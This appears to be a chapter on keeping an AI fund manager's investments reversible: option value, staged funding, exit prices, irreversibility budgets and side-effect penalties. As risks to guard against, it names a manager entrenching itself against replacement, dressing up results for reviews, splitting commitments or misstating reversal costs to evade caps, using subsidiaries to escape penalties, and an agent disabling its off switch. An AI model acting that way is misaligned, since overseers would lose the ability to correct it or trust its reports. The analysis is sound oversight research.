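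If the AI manager had promised the contractors a termination payment of 60 billion instead of 25 billion, finishing the project would become the overseers' best choice once only 92 billion had been spent. A large payment can be fair, but these contractors would lose at most 23 billion from cancellation, including their expected profit, and the AI manager would have to explain the other 37 billion. A payment that falls due when the fund replaces the AI manager, even if the project continues, would be even harder to justify.

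The overseers could hand an asset to another system for a few weeks each year to find out whether only the AI manager can run it. They would also learn roughly what replacing the manager would cost, whether or not it had meant to make itself hard to replace. The trial might understate how well a replacement would do, since a new operator improves with practice. It would also reveal missing instructions and passwords while the manager could still supply them.

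The signs would probably become less useful if the AI manager were rewarded for avoiding them. Soares and colleagues warn that penalizing particular kinds of manipulation leaves an agent with a reason to look for others. Penalties on irreversible actions have the same problem.

### Telling entrenchment from good long-term investment

A good power station takes years to build, needs long contracts and is hard to resell at a good price, so an honest AI manager that invests for the long term will show several of the signs. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 AI managers deliberately make themselves costly to correct, and that a sign appears in 80 percent of their portfolios and 40 percent of the others. The sign would then appear in 40 of their portfolios and 380 of the others, so fewer than one in ten of the managers with the sign would have done anything wrong.

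A better test is to ask the AI manager, before it commits the money, for the best reversible alternative and its expected return. Suppose the specialised plant has an expected profit of 30 billion. A version built from standard machines would earn 24 billion, but would resell for 60 percent of its cost instead of 35 percent. If the fund stopped the project after spending 200 billion, it would get back 120 billion from the standard version and 70 billion from the specialised one. Choosing the specialised plant therefore means risking an extra 50 billion loss for an extra 6 billion of profit. The overseers might still agree to it if they were very unlikely to stop the project.

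With a dam, the best reversible alternative might earn only 5 billion, and the AI manager could then easily defend its choice. One such comparison is weak evidence of motive, but overseers should worry if the manager repeatedly gives up a lot of recoverable money for very little extra profit. Since the manager could also understate the return on the alternative, they should get a second estimate from engineers who do not know which version it prefers.

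The overseers could also test the AI manager in a simulation by offering it the same two versions many times and varying how likely they are to change their minds. If they would change their minds for good reasons, a higher chance of this makes the reversible version more valuable to the fund, so a manager that serves them should choose it more often. A manager that protects its plans would choose the specialised plant more often, while the choices of one with utility indifference would not change. A manager that recognised the simulation might behave differently in the real fund, so the overseers should also check whether its past investments shifted towards irreversible projects when an override seemed likely.

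## How much it is worth to keep an investment decision open

In the last example, the specialised plant could earn 6 billion more than the standard one but could also lose 50 billion more, so the standard plant is the better choice if the chance of stopping is above about 11 percent. The overseers could also wait and learn more before choosing either plant. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can be a reason to delay even a project that looks profitable today.

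### Forests and factories

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) introduced the idea that keeping a decision open has value when a development can't be undone. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

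Suppose a road through a forest would bring a benefit of 2 this year. Its later benefits will total either 10 or −6, with equal chances, depending on how much traffic grows and how much people come to value the forest. The later benefits average 2, so a planner who uses averages expects 4 from building now and 2 from building next year, and builds now. But by next year the planner will know which case is true and will build only in the good one, which is worth 5 on average. Waiting is therefore better. The option value is the difference between that 5 and the 2 that the planner had expected from waiting:

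option value = E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*])

*B* is the later benefit of building, *P* is the later benefit of preserving the forest, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The option value is never negative, because knowing more can't make the best choice worse on average.

A high enough immediate benefit can still justify building. If the road brought 4 this year, building now would be worth 6, compared with 5 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher only told planners to count the flexibility lost in an irreversible project as a cost, and never told them to avoid such projects.

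The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later gave companies similar advice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, describes their example of a factory whose product may rise or fall in price. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the factory costs 100 and earns 10 this year. From next year it will earn either 15 or 5 a year forever, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If the company builds now, the earnings are worth 110 on average, a profit of 10. If it waits a year, it builds only if earnings rise, and then pays 100 for a factory worth 165. A one-in-two chance of making that profit of 65 next year is worth about 29.5 today. The company should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

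Fisher shows that the forest and factory models are mathematically equivalent. In both, being able to postpone an investment has value only if the investor can learn something by waiting, and the information has value only if the investor can still act on it. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, expresses this as a rule that an investor should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of what they would learn by waiting.

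### What an exit right is worth

If an AI manager proposes a project that costs 100 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 160 or 20, the overseers can wait to learn which before deciding. They then invest only if it is worth 160, so they gain 60 half the time, an average of 30 before subtracting the cost of delay. An exit right also keeps the decision partly open, because it lets the fund leave a project and get a stated sum back.

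| In the bad case, the fund | Investing now yields | Waiting yields |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers nothing and keeps a project worth 20 | −10 | 30 − cost of delay |
| Leaves and recovers 35 | −2.5 | 30 − cost of delay |
| Leaves and recovers 90 | +25 | 30 − cost of delay |

A recovery of 35 is about what the average industry's fixed assets would fetch in a bankruptcy. At that level, investing now loses money on average, so the overseers should wait, or drop the project if delay costs more than 30. Investing now breaks even at a recovery of 40. At a recovery of 90, investing now is the best choice if delay costs more than 5.

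The right to recover 90 adds 35 to the value of investing now, but the fund should pay less than that for it, because without the right it would wait or decline to invest.

| Cost of delay | Best choice without the right | Best choice with the right | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Wait: 28 | Wait: 28 | 0 |
| 10 | Wait: 20 | Invest now: 25 | 5 |
| 30 or more | Decline: 0 | Invest now: 25 | 25 |

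An exit right is worth most when a project cannot wait. It is worth nothing if the overseers can delay the project at little cost while they learn more.

Part of the cost of delay is lost income. If the project would earn 12 in its first year in the good case, a year's delay costs 6 on average, which is enough to make investing now with the right to recover 90 the better choice. The price of the project may also rise, a possibility that earlier work on irreversible investment usually ignored, as Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995) point out in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*. If the project's cost rose from 100 to 110 in a year, waiting would yield 25 instead of 30, even before counting the lost income.

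Abel and colleagues also show that greater uncertainty does not always favour waiting, because it raises the value of both the chance to invest later and the right to sell. Suppose the project could be worth 180 or nothing, instead of 160 or 20, with the average still 90. Waiting then yields 40 instead of 30, and investing immediately with the right to recover 90 yields 35 instead of 25, so the gap between them stays at 5.

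### Whether investors really wait

Mining companies seem to take option value into account. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines added capacity and how much they added. Option theory explained both reasonably well, while the data contradicted the simpler rule of investing whenever expected profit is positive. In a laboratory study, *Experimental evidence on the irreversebility effect*, people who expected to learn more later took less irreversible positions, as Henry had predicted.

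Neither result shows how much uncertainty delays investment. Gulen and Ion came closer by measuring the fall in investment when policy uncertainty rose, which was larger where investments were hard to reverse. Option value would produce that difference, though other causes might too. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. However, patenting does not directly measure investment in factories, and the companies may have feared the cost of lawsuits rather than wanted to wait for more information.

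A public fund may also have a reason to invest sooner than these models imply. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but not to people who are very unwilling to shift consumption from one year to another. Citizens who depend on a steady dividend from the fund might be such people.

### Learning about the manager

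While overseers wait, they learn about the AI manager as well as its projects. If they discover that it overestimates the demand for steel, they have reason to doubt every steel project it has chosen, including those that still look profitable.

Suppose the AI manager proposes ten projects, each costing 100 and equally likely to be worth 160 or 20. If its errors are unrelated, building the first project reveals nothing about the other nine. If all ten depend on the same judgement, they succeed or fail together, so the overseers can build one and see how it turns out before deciding on the rest. The first project loses 10 on average. The overseers build the other nine only if it succeeds, which happens half the time. Those nine then gain 60 each, or 540 in total, which adds 270 on average. Building one project first therefore gains 260 on average, minus the cost of delaying the other nine,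 while building all ten at once loses 100 on average.

A shared error makes the first project's result informative about the rest, though it doesn't make any single project worse on average. The overseers can use that information only if they have not yet built the other projects or can still exit them. Suppose the fund has built all ten, each with the right to recover 90, and the overseers have time to investigate only one before the rights expire. With unrelated errors, exiting the investigated project saves 70 half the time, or 35 on average. With a shared error, the overseers can use one investigation to decide whether to exit all ten, which saves 350 on average.

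Real evidence about a manager would be weaker than this. Suppose a sound manager's projects succeed 80 percent of the time and a flawed manager's 20 percent, and the overseers think the manager is equally likely to be sound or flawed. After one success, the next project has a 68 percent chance of succeeding and an expected profit of about 15. Building one project and then deciding on the other nine is now worth about 58 instead of 260. This is still better than building all ten at once, but the overseers could wrongly judge a sound manager to be flawed because of one unlucky project.

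That shared errors make reversibility more valuable is an inference when applied to an AI fund manager. The closest published argument concerns technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which every sector can adopt a promising new technology, such as generative AI, that may turn out to be harmful across many of them. Some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology only if

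yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Suppose a sector would gain 2 a year by adopting a new technology, the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, and a sector stuck with the technology after a disaster would lose 300. If half of the adopting sectors would be stuck, the expected loss is 3 a year, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should wait. If only a fifth would be stuck, the expected loss is 1.2 a year and the sector should adopt immediately. Each year without a disaster makes a future one seem less likely, so adoption spreads gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology generally calls for slower adoption in the long run, because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A very capable AI manager might call for similar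 caution if its mistakes grew with its abilities.

A shared error can also lower resale prices just when the overseers need to sell. If the AI manager was wrong about steel demand in general, other steelmakers won't want its mills either, and the fund might get less than 35 for each. An exit price promised in advance doesn't fall with the market, provided that whoever promised it can pay for all the mills at once.

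### The case for acting now

A fund that owns most of an economy's productive capital may be the only investor able to build a power station. If its overseers delay the project until they are more certain, factories go without the electricity it would have supplied. Delaying one project by a year may do little harm, but routinely delaying projects would slow the whole country's growth.

Some projects succeed only because the investor can't leave. Suppliers and workers may not move to a new industrial town if they think the fund might abandon it, so an exit right meant to insure against failure can also make failure more likely. Suppose that giving up every exit right would raise the chance of success in the example from 50 to 80 percent. Investing now would then yield 32 on average, compared with 25 from investing with the right to recover 90 and 30 from waiting at no cost.

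Starting small can also give the wrong answer. Factories in the Tennessee Valley seem to have attracted more factories, and a factory built alone might fail where ten would have prospered. If overseers tested the region with a single factory and it failed, they would conclude that the manager was wrong.

Declining to invest can also be irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. Engineers who can't find work may leave the country, and another owner may build on the only suitable site. If the opportunity in the example has a 40 percent chance of disappearing during the wait, waiting yields only 18, compared with 25 for investing now with the right to recover 90. If an old coal plant pollutes a river until its replacement opens, that damage also counts against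 delay.

These are serious objections to a general rule of waiting, but not all of them count against exit rights. An exit right is worth more when delay is expensive. The fund has a reason to do without an exit right only if suppliers need a firm promise. The overseers should ask for evidence that such suppliers exist, since an AI manager that wanted to protect its plans could make the same argument.

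### When only building gives the answer

Waiting has option value only if the investor learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. Biologists can look for medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, but an oil company usually has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site contains enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann think cases like the forest are often more relevant to environmental harm. Even in cases like the oil site, they add, the amount of development needed matters, because a few wells may reveal almost as much as a whole oil field.

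Gans applies this distinction to AI adoption and argues against slowing it down in general. In his model, the more widely people use the technology, the more likely harm is to show up in the first period. If adoption is reversible, a regulator may do best to adopt fully at once, find out quickly whether the technology is harmful, and withdraw it if necessary.

The same model also applies to a new type of plant. Suppose each unit of capacity brings a benefit of 1 a year but causes damage of 3 a year if the plants are harmful, and next year counts 90 percent as much as this year. The best amount to build in the first year is then as follows.

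| Chance that the plants are harmful | If the fund can reverse them | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | All of them | About 59% |
| 45% | All of them | None |

If there is a 45 percent chance that the plants are harmful, building all of them loses 0.35 per unit on average in the first year. But the fund then learns whether they are harmful and keeps them only if they are not, which is worth about 0.5 per unit in the second year. If the fund couldn't close the plants, building them wouldn't be worth the risk. So even when building is the only way to find out, overseers can justify learning much faster if they can reverse their investments.

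In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides how fast to expand a technology that nobody can scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or profit too much from success. The regulator can tax the company or limit its expansion, and learns both from the expansion and from the passage of time.

They prove that the best worst-case policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the total scale at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, using only its own information. The company may go slower, for example if it has learned of a danger or wants to keep its options open. Under their assumptions, the regulator does at least as well on average with this policy as it would by choosing the scale directly. If the set of possible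 scales is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

If the same reasoning applied to a fund, overseers could cap the total that an AI manager may commit irreversibly at each date and leave it free to commit less. They would not need to know exactly what the manager knew or how strongly it favoured risky projects. The proof requires that the company and the regulator agree on whether expansion is good or bad once they know the facts, however differently they weigh the gains and losses. It therefore doesn't cover an AI manager that would want to expand a project even after learning that it was harmful. The cap would limit the damage such a manager could do, but it wouldn't make the manager's choices below the cap any safer.

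## Writing staged and reversible commitments into the mandate

Overseers could write a cap on irreversible commitments, among other terms, into the AI manager's mandate, which defines what it may do with the fund's money. They have to do this before it invests, because the ways of lowering reversal cost that Zhai and colleagues list, such as making actions reversible or postponing irreversible ones, all have to be in place by then.

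The table lists six terms in the order a drafter would need them. Most are adapted from ordinary contracts and investment, and applying any of them to an AI manager is an inference.

| Term | What it prevents | How a manager could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Money released in stages | Spending most of the money before anyone checks the project | Buying the parts that are hardest to resell first, or making early results look good |
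| Exit price fixed in advance | Long disputes over what the fund owes | Agreeing to a very high price, or making extra promises elsewhere |
| Reserve for termination payments | Continuing a bad project for lack of cash to leave it | Borrowing against the reserve |
| Limit on the speed of buying | A holding that takes years to sell | Buying through companies the fund controls |
| Preference for assets with other uses | Low resale prices | Describing a specialised asset as standard |
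| Cap on reversal cost between reviews | Many small commitments adding up to a large loss | Splitting commitments or understating what they would cost to undo |

### Releasing the money in stages

Venture capitalists commonly fund young companies in stages and may refuse to fund the next one. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and a higher market value relative to book value. Such companies would have little to sell if they failed, and outsiders find it hard to judge their prospects.

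By the same reasoning, overseers should review a software project more often than a warehouse. But Gompers studied when investors monitor companies, so the study doesn't show how much a public fund would gain by copying those investors.

The invented plant gives a rough idea of the gain. Suppose the overseers had released the plant's 300 billion in four parts of 75 billion and reviewed the project after each of the first three. As before, the finished plant would be worth 180 billion, and an unfinished one would resell for 35 percent of what the fund had spent. The amounts below are in billions.

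| Spent by the review | Loss if the fund stops, no termination payment | Loss if it stops and pays 25 | Loss if it finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 48.75 | 73.75 | 120 |
| 150 | 97.5 | 122.5 | 120 |
| 225 | 146.25 | 171.25 | 120 |

Stopping at the first review loses about 49 billion. If the overseers find the fault only at the third review, their best option is to finish the plant, which loses 120 billion. The point of no return is at about 185 billion without termination payments, and the first two reviews come before it. A termination payment of 25 billion moves that point to 146 billion, so only the first review comes before it.

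Contractors will probably charge more if the fund has promised them only the next part of the work. Suppose they add 15 billion to the cost of the programme and get no termination payment. Stopping at the first review saves 71.25 billion compared with finishing, so staging pays if

chance of rejection × 71.25 > 15

The chance of rejection therefore has to exceed about 21 percent. If the contractors collect the extra money only on the parts they build, the threshold falls to about 18 percent.

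This assumes that the first review always reveals the fault. If it revealed only half the faults, and the overseers noticed the rest too late, the threshold would be 42 percent. If it revealed fewer than about one fault in five, staging would lose money even if every project were bad.

The fund could instead promise the contractors 25 billion if it stops. That costs less on average than paying 15 billion extra every time, if the chance of stopping is below 60 percent. However, the promise makes the second review useless in this example, so it suits projects whose faults are likely to show early.

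The parts don't have to be equal. Releasing 25, 50, 75 and then 150 billion would put all three reviews before the 185 billion mark, and stopping at the first review would lose only about 16 billion. The overseers would have less evidence at that point, so the first part should pay for whatever is most likely to reveal a fault, such as a soil survey or a trial production line.

The mandate also has to say what each part may buy, because a limit on the total would not prevent the AI manager from spending the first 75 billion on machines that resell for 10 percent of their cost. Stopping would then lose 67.5 billion instead of 48.75 billion.

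#### Dressing up results to pass a review

A review also gives the people under review a reason to look successful. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) model an entrepreneur who inflates a project's short-term results so that the investor won't abandon it. In an earlier working paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they found that the entrepreneur always does this under an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

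Their remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares in the company. Inflated results still make the investor less likely to close the project. But they also make the investor more likely to take the shares, which leaves the entrepreneur with less of the profit. A well-designed contract can therefore remove the gain from inflating results.

Convertible debt might discourage false reports from a contractor that owns part of a project, but an AI manager has no profit of its own to lose. Overseers would need another way to make false reports less useful to it. They could have independent engineers inspect the site, without announcing beforehand which results the engineers will check. Otherwise, the manager could prepare for a review that counts finished buildings by putting up buildings quickly and leaving the difficult machinery until later.

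### Fixing the price of leaving and saving for it

A termination payment should compensate contractors without making it too expensive to stop. In the example, the fund's point of no return comes when it has spent

(120 − termination payment) / 0.65

The overseers can use this formula to check an exit price against their review dates. A payment of 13 billion, which covers the contractors' costs in the earlier example, puts the point of no return at about 165 billion, so the second review, at 150 billion, is still useful. A payment of 23 billion, which also covers their lost profit, puts it at about 149 billion, just before the second review. Any payment above 22.5 billion makes that review too late to be useful.

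The drafter could solve this by scheduling reviews for when the contractors have the least to lose. If the contractors order machines for the next part only after the overseers approve it, they have few costs to recover at the review, so a small payment is fair. The contract could set a separate exit price for each review date and a higher price for leaving between reviews.

The overseers must be able to use the clause without the AI manager's agreement. The mandate should also require their approval for any exit price above the amount set by a formula based on the contractor's likely loss. A published law should state that the AI manager has no authority to promise more.

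The fund also needs a cash reserve to pay these prices. Without one, the overseers may have to sell shares at a bad time or ask parliament for money, and continuing a project for another year may look easier. Suppose the fund has ten projects, each with an exit price of 25 billion and a 20 percent chance of rejection. It will owe 50 billion on average. If the projects fail independently, a reserve of 100 billion will be enough about 97 percent of the time. But if they all rest on the same mistaken forecast, the fund could owe 250 billion at once.

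Money held in reserve earns less than money invested in power stations. If the difference is 2 percentage points a year, a reserve of 100 billion costs 2 billion a year in forgone returns, and one of 250 billion costs 5 billion. The larger reserve is hard to justify for most funds, but overseers could hold the smaller one and arrange to borrow the rest.

The AI manager should not control the reserve or be able to pledge it as security for loans. The reserve also shouldn't consist of shares in the same market, because if people discovered that the AI manager had misjudged the economy, the shares might fall in price just when the fund needed to sell them. Foreign government bonds would probably be safer. The mandate should forbid anyone to spend the reserve on finishing a project, because otherwise the extra cash would make it easier to rescue projects.

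### Limits on buying speed and on specialised assets

For shares, the overseers could limit buying to the pace at which they would be willing to sell. Five percent of the invented market's turnover is 400 billion a year, or 100 billion a quarter. With quarterly reviews, the AI manager could buy at most 100 billion of unwanted shares before the overseers stopped it, and they could sell those in another quarter.

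Halving the purchase from 200 to 100 billion cuts the shortfall on its resale to a quarter, because the fund sells half as many shares and the price of each falls half as far. At a multiplier of 5, the shortfall drops from 12.5 billion to about 3.1 billion. That saving is small compared with the 130 billion lost on the plant, so a drafter should not put much effort into this term unless the AI manager can take over whole companies. The limit has to include purchases by companies the fund controls, or the AI manager could buy through one of them.

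A preference for assets with other uses is worth far more. If standard machines let the fund resell the unfinished plant for 60 percent of what it has spent, and the finished plant is still worth 180 billion, then there is no point of no return before completion. Even after spending 225 billion, the fund would lose 90 billion by stopping and 120 billion by finishing, so all three reviews would be useful.

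A standard plant may of course be less productive, so a ban on specialised assets would be too strict. The drafter could instead require the AI manager to add a charge to each project's cost before comparing it with others:

charge = chance of rejection × expected reversal cost

If the fund is likely to have spent 200 billion by the time anyone finds a fault, and the chance of rejection is 20 percent, this adds 26 billion to the cost of the specialised plant and 16 billion to that of the standard one. The specialised plant then needs a clear advantage to be chosen. Someone other than the AI manager has to estimate the resale value, because the manager could easily call a plant "standard" in its proposal. Even a machine that many factories use may be worth little without software that only one of them has.

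### A cap on reversal cost between reviews

Each project may pass its own checks while all of them together put too much of the fund at risk. A cap on the total addresses this. Two papers on AI agents include the idea. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes, but does not test, an "irreversibility budget" for military agents. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1, and when the sum reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person authorises more. In an invented scenario, eight drones have a limit of 5 each but a group limit of 25, so they cannot all use their full allowance.

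Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, developed the idea further and measured the budget by the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. Before an agent acts, a separate program estimates this loss cautiously, at a level that the real loss should exceed only 5 percent of the time. The agent may act only if

charges so far + charge for this action ≤ budget

A public fund could use the same rule with reversal cost as the charge and a review at the end of each budget period, though nobody appears to have tried this. With a cap of 65 billion and the recovery rates used so far, the rejected shares would use 12.5 billion and the first part of the plant about 49 billion, so both would fit. The whole rejected portfolio would have needed 167.5 billion, so the AI manager would have had to ask first. If the plant were more cautiously estimated to resell for only 17 percent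 of its cost, its first part alone would use about 62 billion, and the AI manager would have to choose between the plant and most of the shares.

Mohammadi tested the rule in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents, each with its own limits. The organisation could tolerate an unrecoverable loss of 250,000 dollars, and news of a price rise gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. With individual limits alone, the total loss exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, the total loss never exceeded the tolerance and averaged about half of it.

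Stopping the agents only after losses appeared worked less well. Total losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the system detected them instantly, and 2.2 times when it detected them late. An override has the same weakness, and a fund may not detect the loss on a plant for years.

#### Splitting commitments

An AI manager that needs approval for any contract above 10 billion could avoid this check by signing eleven contracts for 9 billion each. In Mohammadi's simulation, attackers split a transfer of 1.5 million dollars in this way and got all of it past the individual limits. The shared budget let through only 459,000 dollars however finely they split the transfer, because the amount drawn from the budget depends on the money at risk, not the number of actions. A further limit on each participant's share of the budget reduced this to 200,000 dollars.

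Spreading commitments over time is harder to prevent. When the budget reset after each period, attackers who spread their transfers over three periods still got 72 percent of them through. A single limit for the whole time either blocked ordinary purchases or made no difference. A fund's overseers could instead remove a commitment's charge against the cap only after inspecting and accepting the commitment. The unfinished plant would then count against the cap until someone had inspected it, even if a new period had begun.

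#### A manager that estimates its own reversal costs

The cap depends on each action being charged accurately. When Mohammadi let colluding agents describe final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77 percent of runs. He therefore does not let agents control the estimates, and he charges any action the system cannot identify at the highest rate that might apply. For a fund, that could mean charging a new kind of plant as a total loss until an independent appraiser has valued it.

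Underestimates are also more dangerous than overestimates. Halving the correct charges led to excessive losses in 32 percent of runs. Quadrupling them blocked 95 percent of the proposed spending, which is very costly, but people would notice and correct it.

Even honestly set charges can be too low when several things go wrong at once. When the price alert also cut the recoverable share of the agents' money from 75 to 25 percent, losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 percent of runs, although each charge was reasonable on its own. Raising the charges during the crisis helped only if the system reacted almost immediately. Overseers should therefore charge more for a second steel plant than for the first, because if the fund has to sell both, each will lower the other's resale price.

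The simulation's prices and recovery rates are invented, so its percentages are not estimates of how often a fund's cap would fail. The simulation also shows that a cap can delay later decisions. After the agents had used up the budget on the price alert, ordinary purchases had to wait for the next period. Similarly, an AI manager that had used its allowance on a steel plant could not start an urgent power station. Mohammadi lets a person approve exceptions from a separate, limited allowance, which records the extra risk instead of hiding it by raising the cap.

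### Projects and reviews that defeat staging

Some projects, such as tunnels, are useless until they are complete and have almost no resale value when half-built. For a tunnel with the same costs and finished value as the plant in the example, but no resale value, stopping at the first review would lose the whole 75 billion. The point of no return would come at 120 billion, before the second review. Staging that cost 15 billion would be worthwhile only if the chance of rejection exceeded 33 percent.

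The overseers can sometimes divide such a project differently, for example by opening a railway one section at a time or starting a factory with one production line. For a tunnel, most of the useful reviews come before digging starts, when the fund has paid for only the design, geological tests and traffic forecasts. After that, the overseers may do best to commit to the whole tunnel and get a lower price from the contractors, because an option to stop halfway would cost money and give them very little.

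A different problem arises if the reviews never stop a project. Overseers who approved it may be reluctant to admit a mistake, and a fund with plenty of cash can always pay for one more stage. The fund might then still pay contractors the extra 15 billion and get nothing for it.

The record of past reviews would help show whether they catch bad projects. If a fifth of all projects deserved rejection and the reviews caught them, the chance of twenty approvals in a row would be only about 1 percent. Such a run could also mean that the projects were unusually good, so the overseers need a more direct test. Sahoo suggests sending military agents occasional harmless corrections, disguised as routine orders, to check that they still obey. A fund could similarly test its reviewers with an invented proposal that has a serious fault.

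The mandate can also make stopping the default. Money for the next stage would lapse unless the overseers voted to release it, so they would have to justify continuing. They should set the conditions for release before the project starts, and if they approve a project that has missed those conditions, they should publish their reasons. They could still approve every stage, but there would be a record of when they overrode the conditions and why.

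### Building a preference for open options into the manager

These terms limit an AI manager from outside, but its designers could also try to make it prefer actions that keep options open. Most research on this approach concerns reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains an agent by giving it numerical rewards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its rewards were badly chosen, and correcting the rewards afterwards doesn't repair the equipment.

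#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it makes other situations harder to reach:

penalty = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*c*; *s*), 0)

A state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings. Here *c* is the current state, *b* is a baseline for comparison, and *R*(*x*; *s*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 if the agent can reach *s* from *x* and 0 if it cannot. The designers multiply the penalty by a weight before subtracting it.

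Suppose a site could become a forest, a farm, a factory or housing, and building the factory rules out the forest and the farm. The factory removes two of the four options, so the penalty is 0.5. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight of 40, the agent builds the factory only if the factory earns more than 20.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how an agent behaves. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in grid worlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. An AI manager with the same baseline might block other firms' projects just because they would change the economy.

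The agent made a different mistake when the baseline was what would have happened if it had never acted. It earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then put the vase back to break, which returned the world to the baseline. A fund manager might similarly save a failing factory, receive the reward and then close it. The researchers avoided both mistakes by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and including the action's later effects.

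#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli instead penalise changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(nothing)

*Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* after acting or after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The goals can be random, and in one test five were enough. Knocking over a vase spoils many goals that involve vases, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will often also protect its ability to pursue the one its designers intended.

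The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch lets it pursue every goal better, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. In five grid-world tests, the full method avoided every side effect, including disabling the switch. The version that counted only losses failed the switch test. A version that compared only the next step also failed it, because the shutdown came later.

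Counting gains has a disadvantage for a fund, because the formula would also penalise the AI manager for a new power station that lets factories, hospitals and railways do more. Krakovna and colleagues warn that such a penalty can hinder desirable change.

#### Larger tests and later versions

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The agent builds or removes patterns of cells and should leave other patterns alone. In the task with the most random change, the agent earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 percent of the side effects that the ordinary agent did. In another task, the method reduced side effects by only about a quarter. When the penalty was too strong, the agent stopped moving.

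Choosing the strength is therefore a serious problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it as the agent works. They also replace the random goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models. After each action,

new strength = old strength + step size × (observed loss − target loss)

With a target of 5 percent and a step size of 1, an action that causes a full loss of 1 raises the strength by 0.95, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to the target if a sufficiently cautious agent is safe. They report that the average loss came close to the target in tests on programming tasks and text-based games.

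This would suit a manager that makes thousands of small trades better than one that builds a few large plants. The method can adjust only after each loss appears, and by the time a plant's losses appear, the AI manager may have built several more. An acceptable average also wouldn't help much if the one failure in twenty were the largest project.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks goals strictly instead of choosing a single strength. Low impact ranks below obedience, access to the off switch and honesty, but above the agent's task. An investor that followed this ranking literally would give up any amount of profit for slightly less impact, which might leave it with very little to invest in.

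Current AI agents, which are mostly built on language models, still need some such restraint. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, and 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs included an unauthorised action with side effects. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included one. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested such agents for risky actions, while penalties during training come from older work on reinforcement learning.

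A penalty can help with these agents too. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for other teams, including favours that harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the harm rate in these cases from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the agents also did fewer of all the favours requested, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5 percent.

#### Why a penalty cannot replace the mandate

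*Low impact agency* (2023) explains that an agent can also avoid a penalty on gaining power by creating a second agent that has the power instead, because these penalties measure what the first agent itself can do. A fund manager could do this with a subsidiary. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), however, predicts that an agent that values flexibility will create only helpers it can easily stop or redirect. But that would leave the AI manager in control of the subsidiary, and the overseers need to be able to stop or redirect it themselves.

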